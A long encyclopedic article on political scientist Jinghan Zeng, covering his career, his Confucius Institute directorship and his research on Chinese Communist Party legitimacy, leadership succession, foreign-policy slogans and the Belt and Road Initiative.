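# Jinghan Zeng: a political scientist's path from Chinese Communist Party legitimacy to China's artificial intelligence

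## Education and university posts, from Macau to Hong Kong

Jinghan Zeng (曾敬涵), who also publishes as Michael Jinghan Zeng, is a political scientist at City University of Hong Kong. He studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) keeps power and how Chinese leaders talk about foreign policy. Since 2016 he has also studied what big data and artificial intelligence mean for authoritarian rule. He grew up in mainland China and made his career in Britain, where he ran a Confucius Institute for six years. Politicians in several Western countries have tried to shut these Chinese-funded language centres.

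The CCP has governed China since 1949 and lets no other party compete with it for power. The Politburo Standing Committee, with about seven members, heads the party, above a Politburo of some two dozen and a Central Committee of a few hundred. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012. The party has authority over ministries, courts, state universities, the army and any national plan for technology, which largely explains why people read a specialist on the party about AI. Zeng's graduate training was in public administration and politics. When he turned to AI, he asked whether it would help the party stay in power or weaken it, a question close to that of his doctorate.

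### Macau to Lancaster

Zeng took his first degree at the University of Macau and his master's at the University of Pittsburgh, in 2011. His own biography is the only source for the Macau degree. The Pittsburgh degree is more widely reported, but sources differ on its name. The Conversation's author profile from his years at Royal Holloway lists an MA, while his later biography lists an MPA (master of public administration). The MPA is very likely right, because Zeng said in a December 2025 podcast with the philosopher Brian Wong that he had studied public administration in the United States. The East is Read published the transcript as *China's propaganda machine?*

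He also told Wong that in his early twenties he thought promoting world peace was "a very cool thing", so he went to work for the United Nations in New York, in its Department of Economic and Social Affairs. He had no academic career in mind. But the UN and its place in the international order were not what he had imagined, and he left for England to study Chinese politics properly. Zeng seems to be the source for every mention of the UN job. None gives dates, but the job must fit roughly between his 2011 degree and the start of his doctorate in May 2012.

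Zeng did that doctorate at the University of Warwick under Shaun Breslin, a specialist in China's political economy who later became his co-author. Zeng (2014), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Capacity to Rule*, thanked Breslin as one of very few people who saw any research potential in his application. The thesis, on how the party seeks both public support and unity among its leaders, is dated August 2014, but The Conversation's profile dates the PhD from May 2012 to April 2014. The two dates probably mark different events, since British candidates usually deposit a final copy some time after they submit for examination. The acknowledgements fit that reading, because Zeng already refers there to getting his first academic job. According to his biography, he finished within two years, which fits the April date but is about three months short of the August one. By the time he finished, he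 had four English-language articles in print or forthcoming in journals.

He began teaching with a research methods seminar at Warwick. He also taught at De Montfort University in Leicester at some point before 2015. The author's note to his first book, as reproduced by the bookseller Hoepli, lists him that year as a lecturer in international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London. He became a senior lecturer there and, according to Sichuan University's *Jinghan Zeng* (2021), directed the Centre for Politics in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

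Lancaster University then gave him a chair in China and International Studies. According to his own biography, he was 31 and "one of the youngest full professors in Britain". Interviewers repeat that phrase without adding any evidence. His biography is also the only source for his testimony to the UK Parliament, his advice to the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office, and his grants from the European Commission and Schmidt Futures, though none of these claims is implausible.

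### Director of a Confucius Institute

A Confucius Institute is a centre for Chinese language and culture, usually inside a foreign university. The Chinese government pays for most of it. There are about 500 worldwide, according to *Chinese spy?*, Ma's December 2025 profile of Zeng for the South China Morning Post. The programme began in 2004. Hanban, a Beijing headquarters affiliated with the Ministry of Education, ran it until 2020, when a formally non-governmental foundation took over. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) attributed the change to a wish to rebrand the institutes and make them less politically sensitive. Lancaster's institute opened in December 2011 in partnership with South China University of Technology, in Guangzhou.

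Zeng accepted the directorship in 2018 and started in 2019. It brought no extra pay. He told Ma that he already planned to write a book about it, modelled on the diaries of Richard Crossman, a British cabinet minister of the 1960s.

Each institute has two directors, one sent by the Chinese partner university and one appointed by the host university. Zeng was the host's director and a Lancaster employee, which confused people who assumed that a Chinese national must be Beijing's appointee. He led 20 to 30 staff, of whom five or six were full-time Lancaster employees. Most of the others were teachers on secondment from China for a year or two. In an excerpt from the second volume of his memoirs, published by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, he describes how two or three local staff and the China director interviewed candidates as a panel, and Lancaster made the final choice. The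 institute offered language courses for everyone from primary school pupils to pensioners, calligraphy, tai chi, New Year festivities and, because Zeng studied the subject, dozens of talks on Chinese politics.

Zeng spent much of his tenure dealing with emergencies. During the pandemic, one teacher who had given up her flat and packed her luggage had to leave a plane at Manchester because she had coughed. Beijing then dissolved the headquarters in Zeng's second year, and the campaign to close the institutes followed.

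### The case for closure, and Zeng's reply

The China Research Group (2022), founded by Conservative MPs, calculated that almost all government spending on Mandarin teaching in schools, at least £27 million between 2015 and 2024, went through university-based Confucius Institutes. It considered this degree of integration unusual among Britain's peers, and the approach outdated because the institutes were closely tied to China's education ministry and the CCP. That year Rishi Sunak, before becoming prime minister, pledged to ban every institute in the country. The BBC reported in 2023 that he had dropped the idea.

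The other part concerns spying and free speech. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the CIA had warned in 2018 about Chinese money given in exchange for academic censorship, that the FBI director had told senators his bureau was investigating the institutes, and that a former Canadian intelligence chief had claimed they had links to China's intelligence services. These are warnings and inquiries rather than proven cases, but they come from agencies that seldom publish what they know.

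Zeng answered the charges in *Memoirs of a Confucius Institute Director* (2025), the first of three planned volumes. He does not dismiss every charge, and some of his replies are stronger than others.

Zeng is scornful of the espionage accusation. In the chapter available as Pekingnology's *Jinghan Zeng's Memoirs of a Confucius Institute Director*, he writes that no definitive public evidence supports it and that his teachers were school language instructors with no route into scientific research. Any student could book the institute's rooms or walk through the building, and people collected their graduation gowns there. He jokes that the nearest thing to an intelligence link was the abbreviation for the Confucius Institute Account, CIA. His account is good evidence that Lancaster's institute would have made a poor spy station. His argument that Britain has little left that Chinese intelligence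 would want is much less convincing, and the same chapter grants that scientific collaboration between the two countries raises legitimate security concerns.

Zeng treats propaganda and influence as real but ordinary. He told Wong that the British Council, which promotes British culture abroad, does the same in China, as do Hollywood and the Western universities with Chinese campuses. Wong raised the objection that many people think China's political system makes the difference, and Zeng called this a double standard. This does not really answer the objection, because a critic can accept the comparison with the British Council and still think that money from a one-party state that censors its own universities carries a different risk. The British Council also does not usually run its teaching from inside a host university.

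He concedes most on academic freedom, where he considers the worry legitimate. But he says it applies to any outside funder, including the British defence industry, and that universities can manage it themselves, whereas a national ban would be another kind of state interference. In *Prof. Jinghan Zeng on Confucius Institute and China's Soft Power*, an October 2025 interview published by The East is Read, he said that he never needed Beijing's approval for an event and that Lancaster never turned one down. Talks on Tibet and on the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, went ahead despite resistance. He attributes the resistance to individual Chinese people on campus, not to the Chinese state.

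Some of Zeng's own material supports the critics. A British administrator once designed a flyer with a map that did not show Taiwan as part of China, and the China director threw away the remaining copies to avoid controversy. Zeng tells this as a comic story about a colleague who knew little of Chinese politics. But the director did this without any order from Beijing, which is the sort of self-censorship many critics have in mind. More seriously, Zeng said in the October interview that British universities valued the institutes as a tie to the Ministry of Education, which regulates their campuses in China. That gives a university a reason to keep the ministry happy whether or not anyone asks it to.

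Zeng's more original claim is that the host university is in charge. He makes this his main argument in Zeng (2026), in *Memoirs of a Confucius Institute Director, Volume 2*, and also addresses it in an article for the journal China Review, *Rethinking Confucius Institutes as Chinese Organizations*. He argues that an institute is a joint venture, so its priorities depend on the local university and even on the director's own interests. A second 2026 article, *China's Confucius Institutes Without Headquarters*, in Third World Quarterly, discusses the 2020 reorganisation. In the October interview he said that as a scholar he thought cutting the state tie was right if China wanted soft power (influence through attraction), but as a director he opposed it, because Chinese universities with no experience of sending money abroad now had to do what a specialist office had done for them. He thinks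 Beijing had hoped to save the American institutes, but they kept closing.

However, local control is not a safeguard in itself. Index on Censorship (2021) reported that Matej Šimalčík, who had published a study of Chinese inroads into Slovak universities, received an email asking whether he was sleeping well and suggesting that he should feel stressed when walking down the street. The sender was the Slovak director of the institute at the University of Bratislava, a local director in Zeng's sense.

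Zeng has a stake in the account he gives. He told Wong that he wrote without a specific agenda, but in the memoir he says that one of his key reasons for writing was to defend his teachers against "disinformation". He also ran the institute he describes, and his biography lists the prizes it won. Independent accounts of the Lancaster institute are scarce. The Lancaster University China Centre's *LUCC News, July 2026* (2026) reports a public discussion between Zeng and Andrea Ghiselli of Exeter, who has eight years' experience of Chinese higher education. According to the newsletter, the two gave unusually concrete detail but did not resolve the controversies. The centre belongs to Zeng's former employer, so this report is not fully independent either. His memoir is best read as strong evidence of how one institute worked from day to day, but only weak evidence about the other 500 or so.

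Opposition to Confucius Institutes has hardened in the United States, where the Pentagon designated them a national security threat in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Fund China studies’ to remove need for Confucius Institutes* (2026). The critic quoted in the headline wants democracies to pay for Chinese teaching themselves, which is one answer to Zeng's complaint that those who would close the institutes have no back-up plan. Lancaster's institute was still open in March 2026, when it held an exhibition of ink paintings for its fifteenth anniversary year.

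### Hong Kong

Zeng left Lancaster in April 2025. His memoir dates his farewell party to that month, a University of Oxford event notice says he joined City University of Hong Kong the same month, and he wrote in an op-ed of 22 April 2026 that he had arrived "a year ago". The Oxford notice also credits him with a 13-year academic career in Britain, which is accurate only if the count starts with his doctorate. He has given one reason for leaving. In the first volume, he wrote that hostility to China in British public life had driven out many researchers of Chinese origin and had influenced his own decision.

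He has continued the argument from a distance in South China Morning Post columns, listed on his author page, *Jinghan (Michael) Zeng*. In August 2025 he responded to *Cold Crisis*, a report on Chinese interference in British China studies. He agreed that the field was in crisis, but blamed structural problems in British higher education. In October, after a prosecution for spying for China collapsed, he argued that espionage was hardly Britain's pressing problem. In November, during a row over Beijing's plans for a new embassy in London, he compared the mood to Brexit, saying long-term interests were being given up for short-term populist gain.

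Others in the field also complain about the mood. Brown (2026), in *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, objected that scholars must either accept that China is an existential threat or risk attack as "panda huggers". Other critics see Beijing as the danger to scholarship. In Times Higher Education's *Treat surveillance of Chinese students in UK as 'welfare threat'* (2026), a campaigner against censorship at University College London warned that Beijing-organised monitoring of British seminars endangers students and free speech. That charge does not depend on Confucius Institutes, so closing them would not settle it.

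Zeng is now a professor and head of the Department of Public and International Affairs at City University of Hong Kong, according to the university's *Academic & Teaching Staff*, which lists the geopolitics of AI among his interests. His biography and introductions to his interviews give his title as founding editor-in-chief of Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs, an open-access journal from Cambridge University Press. The journal's own page lists him and Tanya Filer, of the University of Cambridge and the firm StateUp, as editors without ranking them. The journal covers topics from AI and quantum computing to the governance of data across borders, and invites contributions from technologists and policymakers as well as academics.

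## The thesis and first book: how the Communist Party stays in power

Zeng's research began with the question of why the CCP stayed in power when the communist parties of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union lost it between 1989 and 1991. The CCP came close to losing power too in 1989, when mass protests divided its leaders before the army crushed the protests. Some observers expected it to fall soon. The commentator Gordon Chang forecast a collapse by 2011, and in 2011, by which time China had the world's second largest economy, he moved the date to 2012.

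Zeng gave his answer in his 2014 Warwick thesis. Palgrave Macmillan published the book version in October 2015 under the same main title, and Zeng kept both the question and the two survival strategies he had proposed in answer. City University of Hong Kong Press published a Chinese edition, *中國共產黨的執政能力* (Zeng 2016), in June 2016, almost nine years before he joined that university.

### Why growth is not enough

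The usual explanation for the party's survival is economic growth. Zhao Dingxin, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, called government performance the sole source of legitimacy in China. Zeng accepts that growth matters a great deal but doubts that it can explain so much. India and Brazil also prospered, and their governments did not have similar support. Bruce Dickson, a political scientist, found a negative relationship between economic development and popular support in a 2010 survey of China.

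Zeng also points out that people judge an economy partly by what they hear about it. During the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese media contrasted the government's response with the damage abroad, and the party emerged from the crisis stronger. His own example is the debt crisis in the eastern city of Wenzhou. In the Journal of Contemporary China, he argued that the government's widely publicized financial reform there was largely symbolic, and that it kept things calm through the 2012 leadership change without tackling the core problem.

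Growth also brings a difficulty peculiar to communist parties. The CCP's constitution still names communism as its ultimate goal, yet since the late 1970s the party has grown the economy by what Zeng calls quasi-capitalist means. If it is not going to deliver communism, he asks, "why is it there at all?" From 1979 to 1992 party leaders fought over whether a communist party should introduce markets, and Zeng partly blames that division for their paralysis in 1989.

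Zeng concludes that the party needs both popular legitimacy and cohesion, meaning unity among the ruling elite, to survive. He takes his definition of legitimacy from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who considered a political system legitimate if it could create and maintain the belief that its existing institutions were the best for its society. A government can therefore be legitimate in Lipset's sense without being just or elected. Most authoritarian regimes are overthrown by insiders rather than by popular uprisings, and Zeng thinks a split among party leaders would endanger the CCP more than a loss of public support.

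The party therefore keeps revising its ideology to retain public support and settle disputes among its members. It has also tried to make succession follow rules, so that a change of leader does not set off a major power struggle within the party. Zeng had evidence that Chinese leaders worried about both public discontent and internal division. Analysts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, had studied the fall of the Eastern European regimes and blamed it on divided elites, popular discontent that opponents exploited, and Western efforts to undermine support for one-party rule.

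### Formal and informal ideology

Zeng argues that an ideology can have power without believers. Many Western scholars thought ideology in China was obsolete because few people still believed in communism, but Zeng treats it as a political language that officials have to speak in public, whatever they privately think. A leader who openly dropped Mao Zedong would give rivals grounds to attack. Bo Xilai, the party chief of the city of Chongqing, showed how a rival could use ideology when he campaigned for a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee with revolutionary songs and generous welfare policies, until his fall in 2012.

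Zeng's main theoretical contribution is to divide this language into formal and informal ideology. Formal ideology is the official doctrine that goes into the party constitution. It uses communist vocabulary and is aimed mainly at the party itself. It redefines socialism to fit whatever the economy has become, and it establishes the authority of the leader who proposed it. Informal ideology is a looser collection of messages in ordinary language, aimed at the whole of society through schoolbooks, television galas and street slogans. It defends one-party rule mostly by discrediting liberal democracy.

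His fullest example of formal ideology is the Three Represents, which Jiang Zemin, then party leader, put forward in 2000. According to this doctrine, the party represents advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of the great majority. The first item mattered most because it gave the party a theoretical reason to admit private entrepreneurs, whom it had set out to destroy as a class under Mao. Some members were appalled. Zhang Dejiang, later a member of the Standing Committee, argued that admitting entrepreneurs would blur the party's nature. Jiang also tried to attach his own name to the doctrine, but his opponents blocked this as a breach of the norm against personality cults. Zeng acknowledges that the doctrine, though meant to unite the party, also helped to divide it. Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, had to shift the emphasis to the third item, the interests of the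 majority.

A good example of informal ideology is what Zeng calls the "(in)stability discourse", the claim that China needs order to develop, that only the CCP can provide it, and that liberal democracy would bring chaos. Much of the material came from foreign news. When the Arab Spring began, Chinese censors nervously suppressed information about it. After the Egyptian army's coup in July 2013, official media covered the turmoil at length, and a writer in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, concluded that Egypt had proved that democracy causes chaos. An earlier article in the paper had dwelt on Syrian deaths and refugees so that readers would connect democratization with their own safety.

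The line between the two kinds is blurry, as Zeng acknowledges. Hu's Scientific Outlook on Development, for instance, was both party doctrine and a public statement of where the country was going. The best evidence that the distinction is real comes from his separate study of provincial leaders. Those with factional ties to the top leaders were more likely to echo the Three Represents and the Scientific Outlook. Such ties made no statistically significant difference for the Harmonious Society, a softer slogan of Hu's that never entered the party constitution. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if officials use formal ideology to show their loyalty.

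It is harder to show that informal ideology persuades anyone. Zeng cites a survey in which 45% of respondents worried that more democracy might cause instability and 65% thought that too many parties would bring chaos. But a Chinese person who lived through the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent mass campaign of 1966 to 1976, has reasons to fear disorder apart from anything in the People's Daily. Zeng concedes that the effect can hardly be measured. He also expects these messages to become less persuasive over time. For example, the claim that a developing country should put growth before democracy stops working once the country is rich.

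### What Chinese scholars worried about

Surveys suggested that the party was popular. In the 2008 Asian Barometer, 74% of Chinese respondents agreed that their system of government, whatever its faults, was still the best for the country. In his fourth chapter, Zeng examines whether scholars inside China were as confident.

He adapted a method that the political scientists Bruce Gilley and Heike Holbig had used on an earlier stage of the same debate. He searched China's largest database of academic journals for every article published between 1 January 2008 and 1 September 2012 that had "legitimacy" in its title and discussed the legitimacy of the Chinese state or the CCP. He excluded articles on the legitimacy of particular policies, ideologies or other organizations, which left 125. About four in five of the authors worked at universities, and most of the rest taught at party schools,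 where the CCP trains its officials. Zeng read all the articles and coded them on 75 variables, covering how each author rated the regime's legitimacy, what threats and remedies the author identified, and whom the author cited. He then grouped the remedies using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which answers tend to occur together. He also interviewed four influential contributors by email.

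About 40% of the articles described a legitimacy crisis or some lesser challenge, and only two rated legitimacy as high. Zeng emphasizes the contrast with the surveys. However, 58% of the articles gave no overall verdict, so pessimistic articles were a large majority only among those that gave one. The surveys also measured public rather than expert opinion, and a party can be popular while its advisers worry about how long that will last. Zeng himself remarks that people whose job is to look for threats tend to see them everywhere.

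The threats they named were mostly domestic. Socioeconomic inequality and changing values each appeared in 49% of the articles, corruption in 43% and a poorly performing bureaucracy in 39%. Hostile Western forces appeared in only 5%. Authors who worked in richer provinces were somewhat less likely to mention inequality (a correlation of −0.345) or corruption (−0.200). The authors also relied on Western theory more than the official talk of China's uniqueness would suggest. Nearly half cited Max Weber, a third Karl Marx and 2% ancient Chinese philosophers.

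Their remedies had changed a good deal since the period that Gilley and Holbig studied:

| Remedy | Share of articles, 2002–2007 | Share of articles, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Better bureaucracy | 25% | 46% |
| Propaganda | 48% | 38% |
| Civil society | 10% | 27% |
| Economic growth | 50% | 21% |
| Marxism | 34% | 16% |

The sharp fall in faith in growth supports Zeng's case that people inside China did not think prosperity would be enough to keep the party in power. The evidence is weaker for his other conclusion, that these scholars regarded ideology as a leading way to do so. Propaganda was the second most common proposal, but it had become less common since the earlier study, and Marxism's share had halved. The proposals that gained were for a more competent state and more room for society to run its own affairs. No author openly backed the warning of Zhou Benshun, a senior security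 official, that civil society was a "pitfall" designed by Western countries.

Zeng acknowledges that the database contains no work by dissidents, no confidential discussions and no books, and that no one in it could propose replacing the CCP. He also notes that leaders sometimes use academic debate to try out policies they already favour, so an article may reflect official thinking rather than influence it. The database shows what scholars could say in print about keeping the party in power, which was more than many outsiders assumed.

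### Rules for leaving office

The other half of the argument is about succession. Under Mao, being named heir was dangerous. Liu Shaoqi, the first heir and China's president, died after Mao purged him in the Cultural Revolution. The party named the second, Lin Biao, in its 1969 constitution, and he died mysteriously two years later. Deng Xiaoping, who led the country after Mao, also dismissed two of his chosen successors, although without bloodshed. Zeng argues that from the 1980s the party gradually replaced this pattern with rules, some written and some customary, on how leaders gain and lose office.

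The clearest written rule was in the 1982 state constitution, which limited the president, the premier, the head of the legislature and their deputies to two consecutive terms. In 1997 the party set a retirement age of 70 for the Standing Committee, and in 2002 it lowered the age to 68, which gave rise to the saying that leaders stay at 67 and go at 68. The average age of a newly chosen Standing Committee fell from 73.8 in 1982 to 63.4 in 2012. In 2012 seven of its nine members retired. Hu Jintao handed over the party, the presidency and the army together, whereas Jiang Zemin had kept control of the army for two years after giving up the party leadership.

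Zeng tested the importance of these rules in a 2013 article for the Journal of Chinese Political Science. He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. He found that age, combined with the institutional rules, was among the most important factors in who reached the Standing Committee in 2012, and that personal ties to a patron mattered less than they once had.

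One of Zeng's comparisons is weak. He sets turnover of about 56% in the CCP's Central Committee and Politburo in 2012 against roughly 10% in the US Congress, and takes the gap as a sign of the Chinese system's vitality. But the American figures come from re-election rates, which leave out members who retire, and most Chinese leaders leave by retiring. The intervals also differ, since the House of Representatives is elected every two years and a party congress meets every five.

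More seriously, his own evidence shows that the rules seldom bound the man at the top. The age limit of 70 removed Jiang's rival Qiao Shi in 1997, but Jiang, who was 71, stayed. In 2002 a lower limit removed Li Ruihuan, who had just turned 68, while Luo Gan, who was 67, was promoted. Zeng granted that the rules could be manipulated while they were new, but he thought it mattered more that Jiang and his allies then obeyed them. He noted that the political scientist Susan Shirk had wrongly doubted in 2001 that they would step down.

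### The test under Xi Jinping

On 11 March 2018 China's legislature removed the limit of two consecutive terms for the president and vice-president. The China Quarterly's review of Zeng's book appeared online fifteen days later, when the best-known written rule in the book no longer applied to the presidency. In October 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader at the age of 69. This broke the custom that Zeng had described as strictly implemented, but it did not break a constitutional term limit, because the 1982 limit had never covered the party leadership or the command of the army.

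Others broke the age norm with him. General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72, while Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left at 67, though the old saying would have let them stay. Zeng had also written that future premiers first served for years as vice-premier, but Li Qiang, who became premier in 2023, had never held that job. Yet turnover remained high, with four new members on the seven-member Standing Committee. High turnover can evidently occur because a leader is free to choose his own people, so it was never good evidence that appointments followed rules.

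Zeng cautioned that even institutionalized bodies are open to manipulation and that the existing rules could not guarantee unity in the long run. He also noted that Xi put forward his own slogan, the China Dream, within months of taking office, while Hu took two years, and inferred that Xi was the stronger leader. In 2016, he and the political scientist Zhengxu Wang examined whether Xi was fundamentally changing elite politics.

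Zeng's explanation of why leaders would keep to the rules turned out to be wrong. Mao and Deng had personal authority as founders of the state, whereas Jiang and Hu owed their power to their posts. Zeng inferred that leaders like Jiang and Hu would have to strengthen the institutions that gave them those posts. Xi also rose through the bureaucracy, but he used his posts to loosen the rules. A rival explanation, which Zeng mentions but thought incomplete, was that succession had become orderly because no faction was strong enough to dominate. That explanation has held up better, since the rules weakened once Xi was strong enough to dominate.

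Zeng's argument about ideology has held up much better. In 2017 the party wrote Xi Jinping Thought into its constitution, naming Xi while he was still in office, an honor Jiang had sought and failed to get. This fits Zeng's claim that formal ideology establishes a leader's authority, and is hard to reconcile with the view that ideology in China is obsolete. His broader point that the party needs a united elite as well as a contented public also holds, although Xi has pursued unity by concentrating power rather than sharing it under rules. The 2022 congress produced no obvious successor, so the party may still face the kind of succession struggle those rules were meant to prevent.

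## Foreign policy slogans and the Belt and Road

In his work on party ideology, Zeng had noticed that officials repeat a leader's phrases partly to show loyalty. From 2015 he studied the phrases Chinese leaders use in foreign policy, which foreign analysts often took for detailed plans. A series of articles led in July 2020 to the book *Slogan Politics*, which covers three of Xi Jinping's concepts: the "new type of great power relations", on how China and the United States should get along; the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure and investment; and the "community of shared future for mankind", a vision of world order.

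In *Slogan Politics*, Zeng argues that Xi announced each concept with fanfare but as a vague idea, with no clear definition or blueprint, and that officials, scholars and companies supplied the content later. Zeng calls this a "soft opening", a term borrowed from the journalist Ian Johnson. Zeng therefore disagrees with the many analysts abroad who see the concepts as steps in a calculated plan for a world centred on China, and with some analysts inside China who say much the same in praise of their leaders' wisdom.

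### What slogans are for

Zeng defines a slogan as a short, striking phrase that focuses attention and urges people to act. He lists four functions of slogans, the main one being to declare an intention. A short phrase can only declare a broad intention, and Zeng thinks foreign analysts are wrong to read a detailed rationale into it.

Chinese leaders also use slogans to assert power and test support. Within China, slogans work much as party doctrine does. The government likes foreign leaders to adopt its phrases too, because it takes this as recognition of China's rank. One reason to keep a concept vague is that more people can then support it.

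Slogans also serve as propaganda, though Zeng thinks this works mainly at home. Beijing has spent heavily on promoting its concepts abroad but has persuaded few foreigners. Still, the party can present any foreign interest in its concepts as proof that it has restored China's place in the world. Finally, a slogan is a call for ideas from scholars and officials. Leaders expect them to turn it into policy, but many turn it into the policy they already wanted, so a leader can lose control of his own concept.

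These functions are so broad that almost any use of a phrase fits one of them, which makes the theory hard to test as a whole. The testable part is its claim that a slogan is announced first and gets its content later, mostly from people other than the leader. *The Ghost of Asianism in China's Diplomatic Slogans* gives a simpler reason to take slogans seriously, which is that a change of slogan often indicates a shift in how the political elite wants others to see its diplomacy.

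### Reading the Chinese debate

Zeng had already studied how Chinese scholars give meaning to a leader's phrase. *Securing China's core interests* (Zeng, Xiao and Breslin, 2015) examined the debate over "core interests", the official term for matters on which China will not compromise. A 2011 white paper had defined them so broadly, from territorial integrity to the conditions for sustainable development, that it was unclear which disputes they covered.

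The three authors applied the approach of Zeng's legitimacy study to 108 Chinese journal articles from 2008 to 2013 that had "core interests" in the title or keywords. Two coders each read every article and agreed more than 92% of the time.

They found no settled definition of a "core" national interest. Government agencies had an incentive to call their own business "core" because the label might bring them money and power. People in the forestry sector, for instance, promoted a scheme for retiring farmland as a core national interest. About 26% of the articles said that the United States was containing China, and 14% said that Chinese society wanted a tougher foreign policy. The writers mostly reacted to events. For example, all four articles that named the European Union as the challenger appeared in 2009 and 2010, after the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, met the Dalai Lama. Almost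 four-fifths of the articles did not refer to any mainstream theory of international relations.

The study counts opinions and cannot show which ones leaders heard. However, a third of the authors worked at think tanks, and more than half were in Beijing. Zeng and colleagues mention that a central party body had asked for a summary of Zeng's earlier article on legitimacy for internal use. So the party wanted ideas from scholars, though the request does not show that anyone acted on the summary.

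*China's 'new type of Great Power relations'* (Zeng and Breslin, 2016) applies a similar method to 141 Chinese articles with that phrase in the title. In 2009, Chinese analysts and policymakers rejected the idea of a "G2", in which China and the United States would manage world affairs together. Zeng and Breslin found that the mainstream view had since moved to what they call a "G2 with Chinese characteristics". Most writers now described China as both a great power and a rising one, which let them claim high status for China while limiting what others could expect it to do about global problems.

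Choosing articles by title leaves out scholars who ignored the phrase. The phrase's history also complicates Zeng's account, because Zeng (2016), in *Constructing a new type of great power relations*, traced the academic debate to the late 1990s, long before Xi took power. Leaders evidently sometimes pick up ideas that scholars are already discussing.

### How provinces bid for the Belt and Road

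In September 2013, in Kazakhstan, Xi announced the Silk Road Economic Belt, a set of land routes through Central Asia. A month later, in Indonesia, he announced the 21st-Century Maritime Silk Road. Together they became the Belt and Road. Beijing had no correct official map of the initiative, and information on its projects, countries and funding was missing or contradictory. The central government took a year and a half to issue guidelines. *Narrating China's Belt and Road Initiative* (Zeng, 2019) describes what the provinces did in the meantime.

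Provinces wanted a part in the Belt and Road because a place in a national project usually brings money and tax relief, and because many of them badly needed work for their industries. Jones and Zeng (2019), in *Understanding China's "Belt and Road Initiative"*, explain that China had got through the 2008 financial crisis with a $586 billion stimulus, mostly local borrowing to build infrastructure. By the early 2010s the money was gone and many local governments were virtually bankrupt. Steel, cement, glass and several other industries had more than 30% overcapacity. Building abroad would give state firms new customers. *Chinese Provinces Aim to Find Their Place Along New Silk Road* also describes provincial leaders who were anxious about growth and jobs and hoped to get money from two new sources, the $40 billion Silk Road Fund and the $50 billion Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

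In December 2013 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, invited some provinces to a symposium (14 according to Jones and Zeng, 15 according to Zeng). The rest lobbied to be included. Provincial governments paid for research and ran newspaper campaigns to prove their historical links to the Silk Road. Shaanxi and Henan each claimed to be the starting point of the ancient land route, while Fujian, Jiangsu, Guangdong and Guangxi competed to be the start of the sea route. Provinces with weaker claims invented "porcelain" and "tea" starting points.

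The commission and two ministries issued the guidelines on 28 March 2015 under the title *Vision and Actions*. The document highlighted 18 provinces and adopted several schemes that were years old. For example, it told Guangxi to develop an economic zone that Guangxi had started in 2006. Jones and Zeng quote a scholar with links to the foreign ministry, who said that leaders had told the provinces to hand over any plan they had, adding that "we will put it into the basket".

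Surprisingly, the guidelines did not mention Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, or any of its cities. Jiangsu had attended the symposium, and in December 2014 Xi had called it the "intersection point" of the land and sea routes. Two hours before the guidelines came out, its governor was giving a speech on Jiangsu's contribution at the Boao Forum, a major policy conference. A provincial adviser called the omission of Lianyungang, its main candidate port, "mismatched, unwise and unusual", and censors did not remove the remark. The next day a Lianyungang newspaper group published officials' explanations of why the city still mattered. The provincial leadership cited Xi's words and kept its plans, with minor changes.

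Zeng sees this as an open challenge to the central agencies, and it does show that a province could carry on regardless. But the agencies had also turned down Jiangsu, a rich province that had lobbied hard and had Xi's endorsement, so the provinces did not simply write the plan for them. Zeng found no evidence explaining why Jiangsu lost.

The initiative covered China's neighbours in 2013, took in Africa and Eastern Europe in 2014, and was open to every country by 2015. One of Zeng's interviewees attributed this expansion to foreigners' unexpected enthusiasm for joining. Some Chinese analysts had seen the initiative as a response to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, an American-backed trade pact that did not include China. After the Trump administration abandoned the pact, Beijing welcomed even the United States and Japan. By the time he wrote *Slogan Politics*, Zeng thought that domestic actors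 were using the label to justify almost any project they had planned.

### A fragmented state

Jones and Zeng explain this by changes in the Chinese state. Decades of reform have given provinces, ministries and state firms more authority and more business abroad. Central bodies now often act as regulators, setting loose guidelines that others interpret. Lower-level officials can influence a guideline before it comes out, interpret it in their own favour afterwards, or ignore it. They still praise the leader's slogan in public, so the system looks more obedient than it is. In *Security Order and State Transformation in Asia*, Jones (2019) objects more generally to treating states as coherent strategic actors.

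Two ports in Malaysia show the results. In 2013 Guangxi and its business partners agreed to upgrade Kuantan port, with a $3.4 billion industrial park. Two years later neighbouring Guangdong signed a rival deal in Malacca that included a $10 billion port upgrade. Jones and Zeng see little economic reason for two world-class ports on the same peninsula. The Scholar's Stage blog post *The Utterly Dysfunctional Belt and Road* quotes their article at length and agrees with most of it.

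Jones and Zeng answer the objection that Xi is the most powerful Chinese leader in decades by arguing that his tighter party discipline and ideological control produce public loyalty but not control over what officials actually do. They give the example of the coastguard, which Xi created to rein in several maritime agencies that had been competing in the South China Sea. The merger was still incomplete by March 2018, when he moved the coastguard under the Central Military Commission. They count this as evidence of weak coordination, but it could equally show that Xi keeps tightening control until he gets what he wants.

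### The case for a grand strategy

Chubb writes that explanations of the Belt and Road range from a plan to dominate Eurasia to an incoherent product of bargaining below the level of the state. *The Belt and Road Initiative* (2019), an article in *Asian Affairs*, is close to the first view. It compares the initiative to American grand strategy after the Second World War and cites an officially endorsed 2015 book that called it China's top national strategy. *China's Long Term Trade and Currency Goals* (2019) also describes the initiative as a long-term global investment strategy. The party has written the initiative into its constitution.

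Official praise does not prove that the Belt and Road is a strategy, because Zeng's theory also predicts that officials will praise the leader's slogan. The $40 billion fund is better evidence of a strategy, since Xi did not need it just to send a signal.

By Jones and Zeng's definition, a grand strategy needs a long-term vision, the full use of the state's resources and a clear ranking of goals. The Scholar's Stage agrees that the Belt and Road falls short of this, but doubts that any country's foreign policy would meet the standard. If so, falling short does little to distinguish China from other countries. The blog also rejects the conclusion that the party cannot plan for the long term, citing the modernization of the Chinese army over two decades as a counterexample.

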